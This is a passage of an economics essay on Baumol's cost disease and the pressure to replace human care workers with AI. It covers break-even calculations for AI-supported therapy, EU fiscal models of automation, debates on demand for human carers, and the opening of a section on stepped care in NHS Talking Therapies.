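# Economic pressure to replace human care work with AI, and what it does to welfare

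## Why care grows dearer, and when replacing carers is a gain

Care work is paid work that meets another person's physical, psychological or developmental needs, largely through direct contact. Care workers include nurses, psychotherapists, teachers, childcare workers and nursing home assistants. They mostly sell their own time. For more than half a century, economists have expected that time to grow steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods. They call this the cost disease, or the Baumol effect. When a service's productivity grows slowly, its relative cost rises because its wages must keep up with wages elsewhere.

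AI appeals to hospitals and charities that cannot pay for enough human hours, because it may let them manage with fewer. Software can now hold a conversation with a distressed person, comment on a patient's written exercises or take over part of a nurse's monitoring. Using it may help the budget without helping people. Its effect on people depends heavily on who would have received care without it and on what happens to the carers.

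### The two-sector model

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen developed the idea in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), a study of theatres and orchestras. Baumol then built it into a model of a whole economy in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). He sorts economic activities by the role labour plays in the product. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours for decades. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, which nobody can reduce without cutting the music. Teaching is much like the quintet, because people treat class size, a measure of teacher time per pupil, as a sign of quality.

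Most care also belongs to the sector where productivity grows slowly. *Capitalism doesn't care. Care as an economics of shortage*, a 2025 conference paper, gives several reasons. Patients consume care as the carer produces it, so nobody can stockpile it. The skill is in the worker rather than a machine, so every new nurse has to learn it afresh. Competition does little to force improvement, because people who need emergency care or live near only one nursing home can hardly shop around. The same paper calls the automation of care extremely remote, but working AI therapy programmes already contradict that forecast. Baumol was more careful. He described the divide between sectors as a matter of degree, and noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance with a spectacular rise in productivity.

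In the model, care employs $L_1$ workers, each of whom produces a constant amount $a$. Goods employ $L_2$ workers, whose output per head starts at $b$ and grows at a rate $r$:

$$Y_1 = aL_1, \qquad Y_2 = bL_2e^{rt}$$

Both sectors pay the same wage, and it rises in line with productivity in goods, so $W_t = We^{rt}$. Labour is the only cost. Dividing the wage by output per worker gives the cost of one unit in each sector:

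$$C_1 = \frac{We^{rt}}{a}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{W}{b}$$

The cost of a unit of goods stays constant because output per worker rises as fast as wages, while the cost of a unit of care rises without limit. The ratio of the cost of care to the cost of goods is $(b/a)e^{rt}$. The wage cancels out, so the relative cost of care would climb at the same pace even if money wages lagged behind productivity. The argument does require wages in the two sectors to move together. Baumol thought this a safe assumption in the long run because workers can move between sectors. A hospital that froze its nurses' pay while factory pay doubled would eventually have no nurses.

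Suppose this economy has 100 workers, 20 in care and 80 in goods, and each produces one unit at the start. Productivity in goods grows by 2% a year, so it doubles in 35 years, while productivity in care stays the same. Wages, measured in goods, also double, so an hour of care costs twice as many goods as it did at the start.

How the economy responds depends on demand. If people keep spending the same share of their income on care, 20 workers stay in care and produce the same 20 units, while the output of goods rises from 80 to 160. Care shrinks relative to goods, even though the hours worked in care stay the same. Suppose instead that people want goods and care in the old proportion of four to one. With a share $x$ of the workforce in care, that requires $2(1-x) = 4x$, so $x$ is one third. Care's share of labour rises from 20% to 33%, and it produces 33 units. The other 67 workers produce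 133 units of goods, so people have two thirds more of both goods and care than before.

Overall growth slows in the second case because a rising share of workers is in the sector whose productivity does not improve. Baumol's formula for the growth rate is $r/(1+Ke^{rt})$, where $K$ is the starting ratio of care to goods, 0.25 in this example. The formula gives growth of 1.6% a year at first and 1.33% after 35 years, and the rate tends to zero in the long run. Baumol concluded that city budgets, which go largely on schools, police, hospitals and social services, would keep rising whether or not they were mismanaged, and that nobody could stop it.

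### What industry data show

Baumol illustrated his model but did not test it statistically. Nordhaus (2008) did so in *Baumol's Diseases*, using US industry data for 1948 to 2001. Relative prices clearly rose in industries with stagnant technology, as the model requires. Real output in these industries also fell relative to that of other industries, so Americans did not keep the two outputs in constant proportion.

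A recent European study points the same way. Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, in *Productivity growth in Europe*, took 16 countries and 16 sectors from 1995 to 2020 and regressed price growth on productivity growth, with controls for country, sector and year. One extra percentage point of labour productivity growth went with price growth 0.18 points lower across the whole sample, and 0.41 points lower in a core group of six countries that includes Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The sign is right. The size is well short of the full point that the bare model implies. On growth they found no drag to date, because the more productive industries kept expanding. (They also report Nordhaus's estimate of the American drag in two incompatible sizes, slightly over half a percentage point a year in one passage and 0.05 of a point in another, so that number is best left alone.)

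All such tests depend on how well price indexes account for quality. Statisticians usually calculate real output by dividing the value of an industry's sales by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality, it overstates the price rise and understates productivity by the same amount, and together these errors look exactly like the cost disease. This concern is greatest in care, where better and worse treatment can appear in the accounts as the same consultation.

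In *A Satellite Account for Health in the United States*, Cutler, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) measured health outcomes directly. They compared spending with results for older Americans across 80 conditions and found that the productivity of medical care rose by 1.5% a year, so the sector was hardly stagnant. Care for cardiovascular disease improved very fast, whereas care for musculoskeletal conditions grew costly without better outcomes. To apply this roughly to the model, suppose that an hour of care yields 1.5% more health each year while productivity in goods grows by 2%. The cost of a given amount of health then rises by about 19% over 35 years instead of doubling. However, the cost of an hour of care, which is what appears on the payroll, still doubles.

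Another dissent, *Intangibility and Productivity in Public Service Healthcare* (2025), attributes hospital costs more to the rising price of drugs than to labour productivity, and warns that governments use the charge of low productivity to justify austerity and privatisation. The drug-price explanation may well be right for a hospital with a large pharmacy bill, but it applies much less to psychotherapy or nursing homes, where wages are the main cost.

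Recent job figures are consistent with labour moving into care. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* reports that employment in health and social care has grown three to four times as fast as total payrolls in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan since the end of 2023, and is approaching 14 to 15% of all jobs. The firm attributes most of this growth to ageing populations and backlogs, so the figures are weak evidence for the cost disease.

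AI could change this mechanism. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, compared the US industries that use AI most with the rest, across 61 private industries. In 2022 and 2023 the heavy users raised their prices about two percentage points a year more slowly, and labour's share of their costs fell. Highfill and Samuels claim only an association, and it covers two turbulent years. If it holds up, cheaper output elsewhere would make care relatively more expensive, but wages elsewhere might also put less pressure on the cost of care. In the two-sector model, labour is the only input, so wages rise by the full gain in productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, show that when machines take over tasks from people, wages tend to grow more slowly than productivity. Employers of carers would then have smaller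 pay rises to match, so rapid automation elsewhere could produce a milder cost disease than the productivity figures alone would suggest.

### Who can pay for dearer care

In the worked example, people don't need to buy less care when its price doubles, at least on average, because the productivity growth that raises the price also raises incomes. The original 20 units of care cost 20 units of goods at the start and 40 at the end, but total income rises from 100 to 200, so the bill is a fifth of income both times. Even when care takes a third of income, people have 133 units of goods left over, up from 80.

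However, care becomes harder to afford for households whose incomes don't keep up with the average. If a household's income stays the same while average income and the price of care both double, the hours of care that used to take 20% of its income will take 40%, and it will probably go without some of them.

If the state pays for all care, and citizens want care to grow in step with goods, taxes for care have to rise from 20% to 33% of income. Citizens would still be richer after tax than their parents were, but they may vote out the government that raised their taxes. Baumol saw that the problem was worse for cities, which cannot keep raising tax rates when firms and better-off residents are free to move to neighbouring areas. Economists use fiscal models, such as one of the European Union, to try to estimate how much of the gain from automation reaches the treasury.

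Funding for care often falls behind wages without any public debate about tax. Suppose a funder raises a charity's grant each year in line with the price of goods and regards it as protected. If wages grow 2% faster than those prices, the grant buys 2% fewer hours of work each year, about 9% fewer after five years and half as many after 35. Although nobody has decided to cut the service, its managers will look each year for ways to do the same work with fewer hours, so they will be willing to listen to vendors of AI products.

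The cost of care can also go unrecorded. According to *Capitalism doesn't care. Care as an economics of shortage*, a society can put this cost on buyers, on families and voluntary groups, or on taxpayers. When a nursing home discharges a resident early and his daughter gives up work to look after him, the home records a saving but not her lost earnings. Baumol expected a similar shift in services generally, with amateurs taking over work for which professionals had become too expensive. He saw this as a threat to quality.

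### Substitution, augmentation and added access

AI can enter a care service in three ways, which have quite different consequences, and the same product can be used for any of them. In substitution, AI does a task that a care worker used to do, and the employer cuts the worker's hours on it or moves them elsewhere. In augmentation, the worker still delivers the care, but AI makes each hour of their work more productive. In added access, AI serves people who would otherwise have waited for care or received none.

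Whether AI augments care workers, substitutes for them or adds access depends on staffing decisions, and a description of the software alone is rarely enough to tell. Suppose software drafts a therapist's session notes and frees an hour a day. It augments her if she spends that hour with another patient, and substitutes for some of her work if the clinic cuts her contract by an hour. A chatbot that talks to people at three in the morning, when no therapist is on duty, adds access. If the clinic then closes its evening sessions because the chatbot is available, the chatbot becomes a substitute for the therapists who ran them.

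Added access is the easiest gain to overstate because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is rarely recorded. Some people who use a new chatbot would have got an appointment in a month or called a friend. The number of users is therefore an upper limit on the number who gained access, and the true number may be much lower.

Whether a change is a gain depends on how it affects everyone involved. The people who receive care come first, and the effect on them is how much better they fare than they would have without the change, counting anyone it harms. For workers, pay, hours and the kind of work left to them all matter. For example, if software takes the easy cases, therapists spend more of their day on the hard ones.

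Part of what payers save by replacing carers may be a transfer from the carers rather than a gain to society. Society gains a nurse's hours when a service lays her off and she finds equally useful work elsewhere. But if she stays unemployed, the service's saving is mostly her loss, so any estimate of the total benefit should subtract her lost wage.

The last entry is workforce capacity, the hours of trained human work that a service can supply now and in later years. It depends on hiring, retention, training and skill, and a yearly budget leaves most of it out. New therapists and nurses usually learn on straightforward cases. A service that gives all of those cases to software may run well for several years on the experience of staff who trained earlier, then find that it has few people to replace them. A manager with a one-year budget has little reason to consider that later shortage.

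### Savings that are too small, and savings that damage the service

Economists have studied two ways in which replacing labour can go wrong, in care and in other work. The first is automation that saves little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a range of tasks, each done by people or by capital (machines and software). Automation moves tasks from people to capital, which has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect removes work from the people who did those tasks. The productivity effect makes the product cheaper, so firms sell more of it and need more people for the remaining tasks. This second effect is proportional to the cost saving. Some of the work can also return through new tasks that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

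Mediocre automation is therefore the kind to worry about. When a highly productive machine displaces workers, it saves enough money to create demand for labour elsewhere. What they call a "so-so" technology displaces just as many workers but saves very little. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human agents with something most people consider worse. The balance between displacement and reinstatement has also shifted. They estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by almost exactly as much. From 1987 to 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.7% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.35%.

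Replacing a scarce, expensive worker saves more than replacing a plentiful, cheap one. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation appears to have had better effects in ageing countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States. Carers are also scarce in many places, and software that fills an empty post displaces nobody. But care assistants earn little, so a robot that does a small part of an assistant's job saves little in wages. Low-paid care work is therefore prone to so-so automation, except where employers cannot fill the jobs at all.

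The other failure can occur even when the saving is large. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. The answer depends on non-contractible quality, which a buyer cares about but cannot specify and check in a contract. In the paper's model, a manager can put effort $e$ into cutting costs, which saves $c(e)$ and lowers quality by $b(e)$ without breaching the contract. A private contractor keeps the whole saving and bears none of the loss in quality, so he cuts until the last unit of effort saves only as much as it costs him, at $c'(e) = 1$. The socially optimal level of effort is lower, at $c'(e) - b'(e) = 1$, and the difference between the two levels is the excess.

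Hart and colleagues find too much cost-cutting even though they assume throughout that a cut never lowers quality by more than it saves. They add that in reality the damage could exceed the saving, for instance when a prison operator fails to train its guards. But the contractor also has a stronger incentive than a public employee to improve quality, because he can negotiate a higher price for a better service. In their model, private provision works better where improvements matter a lot and cuts do little harm, and rubbish collection is their clearest example.

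Their main application is prisons, where they say the evidence is thin. A Tennessee state evaluation counted 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months at a private prison, against 21 and 51 at two public ones, though differences in how the prisons reported injuries may explain part of that gap. They are more cautious about health care, where the gains from innovation are enormous and so is the potential damage from cutting costs. Competition between hospitals helps less than competition between schools, because patients often cannot tell that a hospital has withheld care to save money, and so do not leave.

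Hart and colleagues wrote about contractors, but their reasoning also applies to any manager who keeps the savings from AI and is accountable only for what is measured. A contract with a helpline can specify how many calls it answers and how fast, but it is harder to specify whether callers feel that someone is listening. In psychotherapy, services that give every patient a symptom questionnaire can include some of this missing quality in the contract, but not all of it, and a service judged by its questionnaire scores has a reason to prefer patients who are likely to score well. Public ownership protects quality only partly, because the manager of a public clinic with a shrinking budget may have few options except to cut what nobody measures.

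### A break-even calculation

A hypothetical service has 1,000 therapist hours, and a course of therapy with a human therapist takes 8 hours, so the service can treat 125 people. Half of the patients recover, but 20% of all patients would have recovered without treatment. The therapy therefore produces 30 extra recoveries per 100 patients, or 37.5 in total.

Now the service considers a course in which AI does most of the work and a therapist spends 2 hours on each patient. (Actual programmes vary, and their real hours come later.) The new course will surely be worse per patient. How much worse can it be before the service does less good than it did? Write $N$ for the number of people who take it and $R$ for the share of them who recover. It matches the old service when

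$$N(R - 0.20) = 37.5$$

If 500 people are waiting, the service can treat all of them in its 1,000 hours, and the break-even recovery rate is 27.5%. A course with that rate would look much worse than one with a 50% rate, but the service would do equal good with either. If only 200 people are waiting, the break-even rate rises to 38.75%. If management cuts the hours to 250 and treats the same 125 people as before, the AI-supported course needs a 50% recovery rate to break even. The software is the same in all three cases, but the break-even rate changes with the number of people treated who would otherwise have gone without.

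In the middle case, treating 200 people at 2 hours each uses only 400 of the 1,000 hours. The other 600 sit idle, or management can remove them. A better plan would use all 1,000 hours by giving 100 people the human course and 100 the AI-supported one. The human course yields 30 extra recoveries, so the AI-supported one has to supply the remaining 7.5, and the break-even rate falls back to 27.5%. As long as hours are short, the AI-supported course has to beat that rate, because the two hours of therapist time it uses per person could otherwise provide a quarter of a human course, or 7.5 recoveries per hundred people. The plan would do better still if staff could tell in advance who needs the longer course.

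These results all depend on the 20% who recover untreated. If a service reports that 25% of the people using its new software recovered, the software has helped one in twenty of them in this example, though the figure may sound like a quarter. The service can't work out how many it helped without a comparison group.

Harm from the AI-supported course raises the thresholds. If 2 in every 100 people on it end up seriously worse off than they would have been untreated, and each such case counts as much as two lost recoveries, the course loses 4 points of value per hundred people and every threshold rises by 4 points. If the human course does the same harm at the same rate, the two harms cancel when both courses treat the same number of people, but not when AI reaches more people, because more are then exposed to the risk.

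| What the service does | People treated | Therapist hours | Break-even recovery rate, no harm | AI-supported course harms 2% | Both courses harm 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone on a list of 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 27.5% | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Treats everyone on a list of 200 | 200 | 400 | 38.75% | 42.75% | 40.25% |
| Cuts hours and treats the same 125 | 125 | 250 | 50% | 54% | 50% |

Rare, grave harms are the hardest to account for. Suppose the software mishandles a suicidal crisis in one patient out of 1,000, and people consider each such failure as bad as 50 lost recoveries. That alone adds 5 points to each threshold. A trial that gave the software to 200 people would have about an 82% chance of seeing no such case, and the researchers could then truthfully report that no serious harm occurred. People on a waiting list can also come to harm, so the thresholds should reflect the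 difference in harm between using the software and waiting.

The payer also has to count the price of the software. The AI-supported course saves 6 therapist hours per patient, but if the licence costs as much per patient as 5 hours of a therapist's pay, the net saving is only 1 hour's pay. When management treats the same 125 people, it removes 750 hours of work and saves the equivalent of 125. This is so-so automation, because it displaces a lot of labour for a small saving. The cost disease increases that saving over time. After 35 years of growth at 2%, a therapist's hour costs twice as much in goods. If the licence has kept pace only with the price of goods, it now costs the equivalent of 2.5 hours, and the saving per patient has grown from 1 hour's pay to 3.5, although neither the software nor the patients have changed. A product that a sensible manager would turn down today therefore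 becomes harder to refuse each year.

With 500 people waiting, all the therapists keep their jobs, but each has four times as many patients and spends a quarter of the time with each, which some would find intolerable. If the service makes cuts instead, it loses three quarters of its therapist hours and depends on the software. If the vendor folds or a regulator withdraws the product, the remaining 250 hours are enough to give 31 people a course of therapy with a human, leading to about 9 extra recoveries, compared with 37.5 originally. The number would stay near that level until the service had recruited and trained new therapists, which takes years.

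## How automation elsewhere changes the budget and the demand for human care

The therapy service in the break-even calculation started with 1,000 therapist hours. In a tax-funded system, the number of hours depends on what the treasury can pay for, and AI will change the treasury's income as well as the price of care. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the European Union and finds that, even if AI makes the whole economy richer, tax revenue at today's rates would not grow enough to buy all the human care people want.

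### Prices and taxes in the European model

They start from an identity for the primary deficit, which is the government's deficit before it pays interest on its debt. Every term is a share of value added, the total value of what the economy produces:

$$b = s_E - \left[\tau_c(1-s_E) + \tau_K(1-s_L) + \tau_L s_L + \tilde{\tau}\right]$$

Here $b$ is the deficit, $s_E$ is spending on public services, and $s_L$ is the share of income that goes to labour, so $1-s_L$ goes to capital. The tax rates on labour income, capital income and private consumption are $\tau_L$, $\tau_K$ and $\tau_c$. The last term, $\tilde{\tau}$, is all other taxes minus pensions, other cash benefits and the rest of government spending, and it stays constant in the main results.

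In the EU in 2023, public services accounted for 18.3% of value added, and labour received 51.9%. The tax rate was 37% on labour and 19.6% on capital, so governments lose about 17 cents in tax for each euro of income that moves from workers to owners of capital. "Public services" includes public administration, defence, education, health and social work, so the results don't separate care from the other services.

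For the cost of those services, Bastani and colleagues use the task framework of Acemoglu and Restrepo. In each sector, capital does a share $I$ of the tasks and people do the rest. If every task takes an equal share of spending, one unit of output costs

$$P = \left(\frac{R}{A}\right)^{I} W^{1-I}$$

where $R$ is the rental price of capital, $A$ is capital's productivity and $W$ is the wage. $R/A$ is therefore the cost of having a machine do a task, and $W$ is the cost of having a person do it. Going by capital's share of income in each sector, machines do 53.9% of market tasks and 22.4% of public-service tasks.

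Suppose machines take over another 5 of every 100 tasks in both sectors, at 20% less than the cost of a person. Unit costs in both sectors are at first multiplied by $0.8^{0.05}$, a fall of about 1.1%. Market firms can now profit by expanding, so they compete for workers and bid up wages until market goods cost the same as before. People still do about 41 of every 100 market tasks, so wages must rise 2.8% to cancel the saving. People still do about 73 of every 100 public-service tasks, so the same wage rise adds 2.0% to costs there. Public services end up 0.9% more expensive relative to market goods, although automation advanced equally in both sectors. They become 1.5% more expensive if only 2.5 of every 100 public-service tasks are automated, and 2.1% more expensive if none are.

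### A richer economy with a larger deficit

In the benchmark scenario, machines take over 5 points of market tasks and 2.5 points of public-service tasks, again at a 20% saving. The government provides as many services as households would choose if they paid the real cost. Output grows by 12% and public services by 11.3%. The deficit rises by 0.87 points of value added, about two thirds of the extra spending the European Commission expects from ageing between 2022 and 2070.

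The cost disease contributes less than 0.1 point of this, and nearly all the rest comes from the tax base. Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 points, and multiplying that fall by the 17.4-point gap between the tax rates on labour and capital gives 0.79 points. Wages rise by 2.8%, while capital income rises by 23%. Because most of the gain goes to the owners of capital, carers' wages put little pressure on the budget, but the treasury also collects less from each euro of growth.

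If the government instead keeps public services at their present level, the deficit falls by 1.54 points and private consumption grows by 17%, so people would buy much more of everything except schooling and hospital care. In the benchmark, an intermediate policy of expanding public services by 7.3% leaves the deficit unchanged. The existing tax system could therefore pay for more care than today, but about 3.6% less than people would want, so hospital managers would experience a shortage even as their hospitals grew.

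Automating public services faster slightly increases the deficit when services follow demand. The deficit rises by 0.83 points with no automation in public services and by 0.92 points with a full 5 points. The extra automation lowers the cost of services, but it also makes the economy richer, so people want more of them, and all of the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital. This is a weak argument against automating care, because people also get more services for the money. With the extra automation, services can grow by 8.6% without raising the deficit, compared with 6.0% without it.

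Augmentation is better for the budget than automation. If AI helps doctors reach a diagnosis or teachers prepare lessons, and they keep all their tasks, services become cheaper and no income moves from labour to capital. The deficit falls whether the quantity of services follows demand or stays fixed. Automation reduces income tax revenue, which gives a finance ministry a reason to prefer augmentation. A hospital doesn't have that reason, because it saves the same amount either way and doesn't bear the tax loss.

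### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Bastani and colleagues present their scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts. A 5-point shift is about as large as the fall in labour's share of corporate income worldwide between 1975 and 2012. The 20% saving has a weaker basis, because it comes from experiments in which AI assisted workers, and the model applies it to AI that replaces them. The size of the saving has little effect on the deficit, which rises by 0.87 points with a 20% saving and 0.92 points with a 30% saving.

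The assumption of full employment matters more. In the model, everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work at the going wage. If some of them stay unemployed, the treasury loses their income tax and pays them benefits, so the deficit is larger than in the model.

In the benchmark, firms can also rent as much capital as they like at a constant price. Bastani and colleagues tried the opposite case, with a fixed stock of capital, which could describe the first years of a rapid change. Displaced workers then compete for the remaining tasks, and wages fall by 9 to 10%. Public services become cheaper relative to market goods, so the cost disease reverses. If services follow demand, the deficit still rises, but by about half as much. Care would be more affordable in this case, but mostly because carers would be paid less.

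Foreign ownership is the most worrying case for Europe, since firms outside the EU may own much of the AI that takes over European tasks. If foreigners own all the capital that automation adds, and governments tax capital income where its owners live, the deficit rises by 2.9 points even if services do not grow. If governments tax that income where firms use the capital, the deficit rises much less.

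| Scenario | Deficit if services follow demand | Deficit if services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (5 points market, 2.5 public) | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| No automation in public services | +0.83 | −1.29 |
| Equal automation in both sectors | +0.92 | −1.78 |
| Benchmark, fixed stock of capital | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Benchmark, new capital foreign-owned and taxed where owners live | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Benchmark, new capital foreign-owned and taxed where firms use it | +0.8 | +0.2 |

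*Changes in percentage points of value added, from Bastani and colleagues.*

These figures leave out a potentially large saving. Pensions and other cash benefits equal 17.6% of value added, and in the main results they grow as fast as the economy. If governments raised them only in line with wages, their share would fall by 1.5 points in the benchmark, and if only in line with prices, by 2.0 points. Either saving would more than cover the 0.87-point increase. Pensioners, many of whom need care, would in effect pay for the services, because their incomes would fall relative to everyone else's.

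Finally, Bastani and colleagues hold tax rates at present levels in their model. They measure the gap that opens at those rates but don't examine how a government should best close it. The gap ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia, mainly because the tax rate on labour exceeds the rate on capital by only about 7 points in Luxembourg but by 29 in Slovakia.

### Whether a welfare state can afford the cost disease

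Economists disagreed about the cost disease in tax-funded services well before AI. *The welfare state and Baumol's law* (Paldam, 2009) describes a dilemma in a two-sector economy where only private productivity grows. If the government fixes taxes as a share of income, public services shrink towards zero as a share of real output, and to hold that share constant it has to keep raising taxes.

According to Bastani and colleagues, Andersen's *Does the public sector implode from Baumol's cost disease?* (2016) finds that public spending at a fixed tax rate remains a constant share of GDP as manufacturing becomes more productive. This is less alarming than Paldam's result but compatible with it. In the 100-worker economy described earlier, a constant 20% tax always buys 20 units of care, a shrinking share of the economy's total output.

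Andersen and Kreiner (2016), in *Baumol's cost disease and the sustainability of the welfare state*, proved something stronger. They call a welfare state sustainable if it can keep providing the same services, leave nobody worse off at any level of income, and still balance its budget. Their proof can be followed in the 100-worker economy:

1. At the start, income is 100, taxes of 20 pay for care, and people spend the other 80 on goods. Productivity in goods then doubles, so income rises to 200.
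2. The government raises each person's tax until it has taken the whole gain. People have the same 80 to spend as before for the same hours of work, so they have no reason to work less.
3. The treasury now collects 120. The same care costs 40, which leaves 80.
4. The government can return that 80 as tax cuts, or spend some of it on more care. Either way it can make people better off without making anyone worse off.

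The surplus is always positive because higher productivity raises the value of all income, while only part of that income goes to public services. Andersen and Kreiner conclude that the cost disease never forces a country to cut its services, and that if services shrink, it is because the government did not raise the taxes to pay for them.

The proof makes two assumptions that make it less reassuring here. First, the government can adjust income tax separately at every level of income, which Andersen and Kreiner accept real tax systems may not allow. Second, the economy contains no capital, so all income is labour income and none of it can shift to a more lightly taxed form. AI is likely to cause that shift. The gain from automation would still exist, and a government that could tax capital as easily as wages could presumably use it in a similar way. This would be harder if the owners of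 the capital lived abroad.

Governments may also choose not to raise the money. In van der Ploeg's model (*Sustainable Social Spending and Stagnant Public Services*, 2007), faster productivity growth in the market sector raises taxes and public employment only under certain conditions, such as when private goods are a poor substitute for public services. Otherwise the result is private wealth alongside poor public services. Bergh (*The Future of Welfare Services*, 2016) sees no immediate threat to the finances of the Nordic welfare states, but expects the cost disease, along with ageing and rising demand, to affect who receives services and how many voters support them.

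Bailey, Anttiroiko and Valkama (2016), in *Application of Baumol's Cost Disease to Public Sector Services*, object to using the cost disease to excuse public managers for stagnant productivity, and see substantial room for improvement. They may be right, and better productivity would let the same taxes buy more care. But the European results suggest that productivity gains would not remove the fiscal gap if they came from replacing staff and people then wanted more services.

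### Imas's case that people will want human carers

The deficit in the European model depends on how much care people want as they grow richer. Bastani and colleagues assume that, apart from the effect of prices, demand for public services rises in proportion to income, and they call this conservative. Their assumption implies an income elasticity of one, meaning that demand rises by 1% when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity were 1.3, demand would grow faster than income, and a rough calculation with the benchmark figures puts the increase in the deficit at about 1.6 points instead of 0.87.

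Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in his 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* that the elasticity will be high wherever a human being is part of what the customer is buying. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and includes nurses, therapists, teachers and childcare workers in it alongside craftsmen and performers. In his account, AI makes ordinary goods cheap, which raises people's real incomes. They soon have enough of those goods, so they spend more of their money on services they value because a person provides them. The cost disease then makes these services more expensive, which adds to their share of spending.

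He draws on three kinds of evidence about income. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of the historical shift between agriculture, manufacturing and services, while changes in relative prices explain about a quarter. In American survey data for 2022, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. Joachim Hubmer found, using data on the whole range of household purchases, that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce.

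This is decent evidence that richer people buy more services. It is much weaker evidence that they want a human to provide them, because for most of the period only humans could. Imas's experiments test that preference more directly, though none of them concerns care. In one, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-generated print by 21%. In another, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others would be prevented from having it. Imas concludes that people want what others cannot have, and that this desire is hard to satisfy. It may well explain the market for art, but it is hardly why patients value nurses. If people keep wanting human carers, it will probably be for other reasons, such as wanting someone to know them and take responsibility for them.

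*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) gives a different reason to expect high demand for carers. AI learns from records, and no record contains what an experienced clinician perceives while sitting with a frightened patient. In Wong's model, humans therefore keep some tasks however cheap computing becomes, and wages for the skills those tasks require rise as AI takes over other work. The argument's weak point is its assumption that AI needs this kind of experience to do the job well. Trials of AI therapy can test this assumption, at least for the outcomes they measure.

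Imas treats the cost disease as good news because expensive human services mean well-paid human jobs. It is good news for carers looking for work, but a health service that has to pay those wages out of taxes still has a budget problem, which gets larger the more Imas is right about demand.

### Objections to the relational sector

In a comment on Imas's essay, Philip Trammell, who wrote Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, points out that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. He adds that we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet performers receive a share of spending close to zero. He attributes this to inventors, who kept coming up with new things to buy that did not need a human. Comparing rich and poor households today can't reveal the effect of new products, because both choose from the same set. Imas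 partly answers this objection in the essay itself, where he says that labour's total share of income may well fall and claims only that a substantial part of the economy will remain relational.

Musicians are a useful test because recordings have competed with them for well over a century. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay by the economist Adam Ozimek, reports that the United States now has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. A reader replied that the population has grown about four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are roughly half as many per person. Both are correct, and together they suggest that musicians' work has survived automation but shrunk relative to the population. Ozimek calls the human touch a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as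 they get richer, and admits that evidence is hard to find. But spending on a normal good can still fall as a share of income, so Imas needs the stronger claim that the income elasticity is above one.

Tastes can also change with experience. When sound films began replacing live cinema musicians in the late 1920s, the musicians campaigned against "canned music", but audiences soon got used to it. People who have only ever had a human therapist may prefer one for lack of a good alternative, and their children may not share that preference. Or people may try AI care and find that something is missing. Patients' stated preferences before they have tried both kinds of care are therefore weak evidence of what they will prefer afterwards.

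The most important objection for welfare is that some people who want a human carer will not be able to pay for one. A reader commenting on Imas's essay doubted that the gains from AI would reach most people in the United States. A model by Pascual Restrepo, described in Fortune (2026), gives some support to this worry. In the model, human work survives very advanced AI, but wages stop rising with the economy because nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Labour's share of income tends to zero. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a related problem with Imas and Trammell. He argued that people who earn their living by serving others will spend part of their money on machine-made goods, while the machines buy no human services in return, so money steadily leaves the human economy. Ozimek's optimism depends explicitly on redistribution,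 which he sees as affordable and as a political problem.

Higher demand from the rich can leave other people with less care. Suppose a town's therapists work 100 hours a week in total, and well-off clients buy 40 of them. If these clients grow richer and buy 60, everyone else gets 40 hours instead of 60 until more therapists have trained. A public service can prevent this by allocating its hours according to need, but only while it can keep its staff. If it replaces some of its therapists with software to save money, patients who can afford a human may go to private clinics, which recruit from the same pool of therapists. Those patients then have less reason to vote for the taxes that pay for everyone else's care.

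## Stepped care in England's NHS Talking Therapies

In 2008 the National Health Service (NHS) in England launched a tax-funded programme of psychological therapy for people with depression and anxiety disorders. It was first called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies and is now NHS Talking Therapies. The programme can't raise its price when more people want treatment, so it has to decide how much of trained staff's time each patient gets. It does this through stepped care, in which most patients start on the least intensive suitable treatment and move to a more intensive one if it fails. Stepped care already uses much less human time than conventional therapy, which limits how much time software can save.

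### How the service divides its hours

People can refer themselves or go through a doctor. Staff check each referral for eligibility and risk, and a clinician then assesses the patient's problems. In the four services in northern England described in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021), the assessment is a phone call of about 40 minutes with a psychological wellbeing practitioner, who holds a postgraduate certificate in brief treatments based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT teaches people to challenge negative thoughts and change what they do about them.

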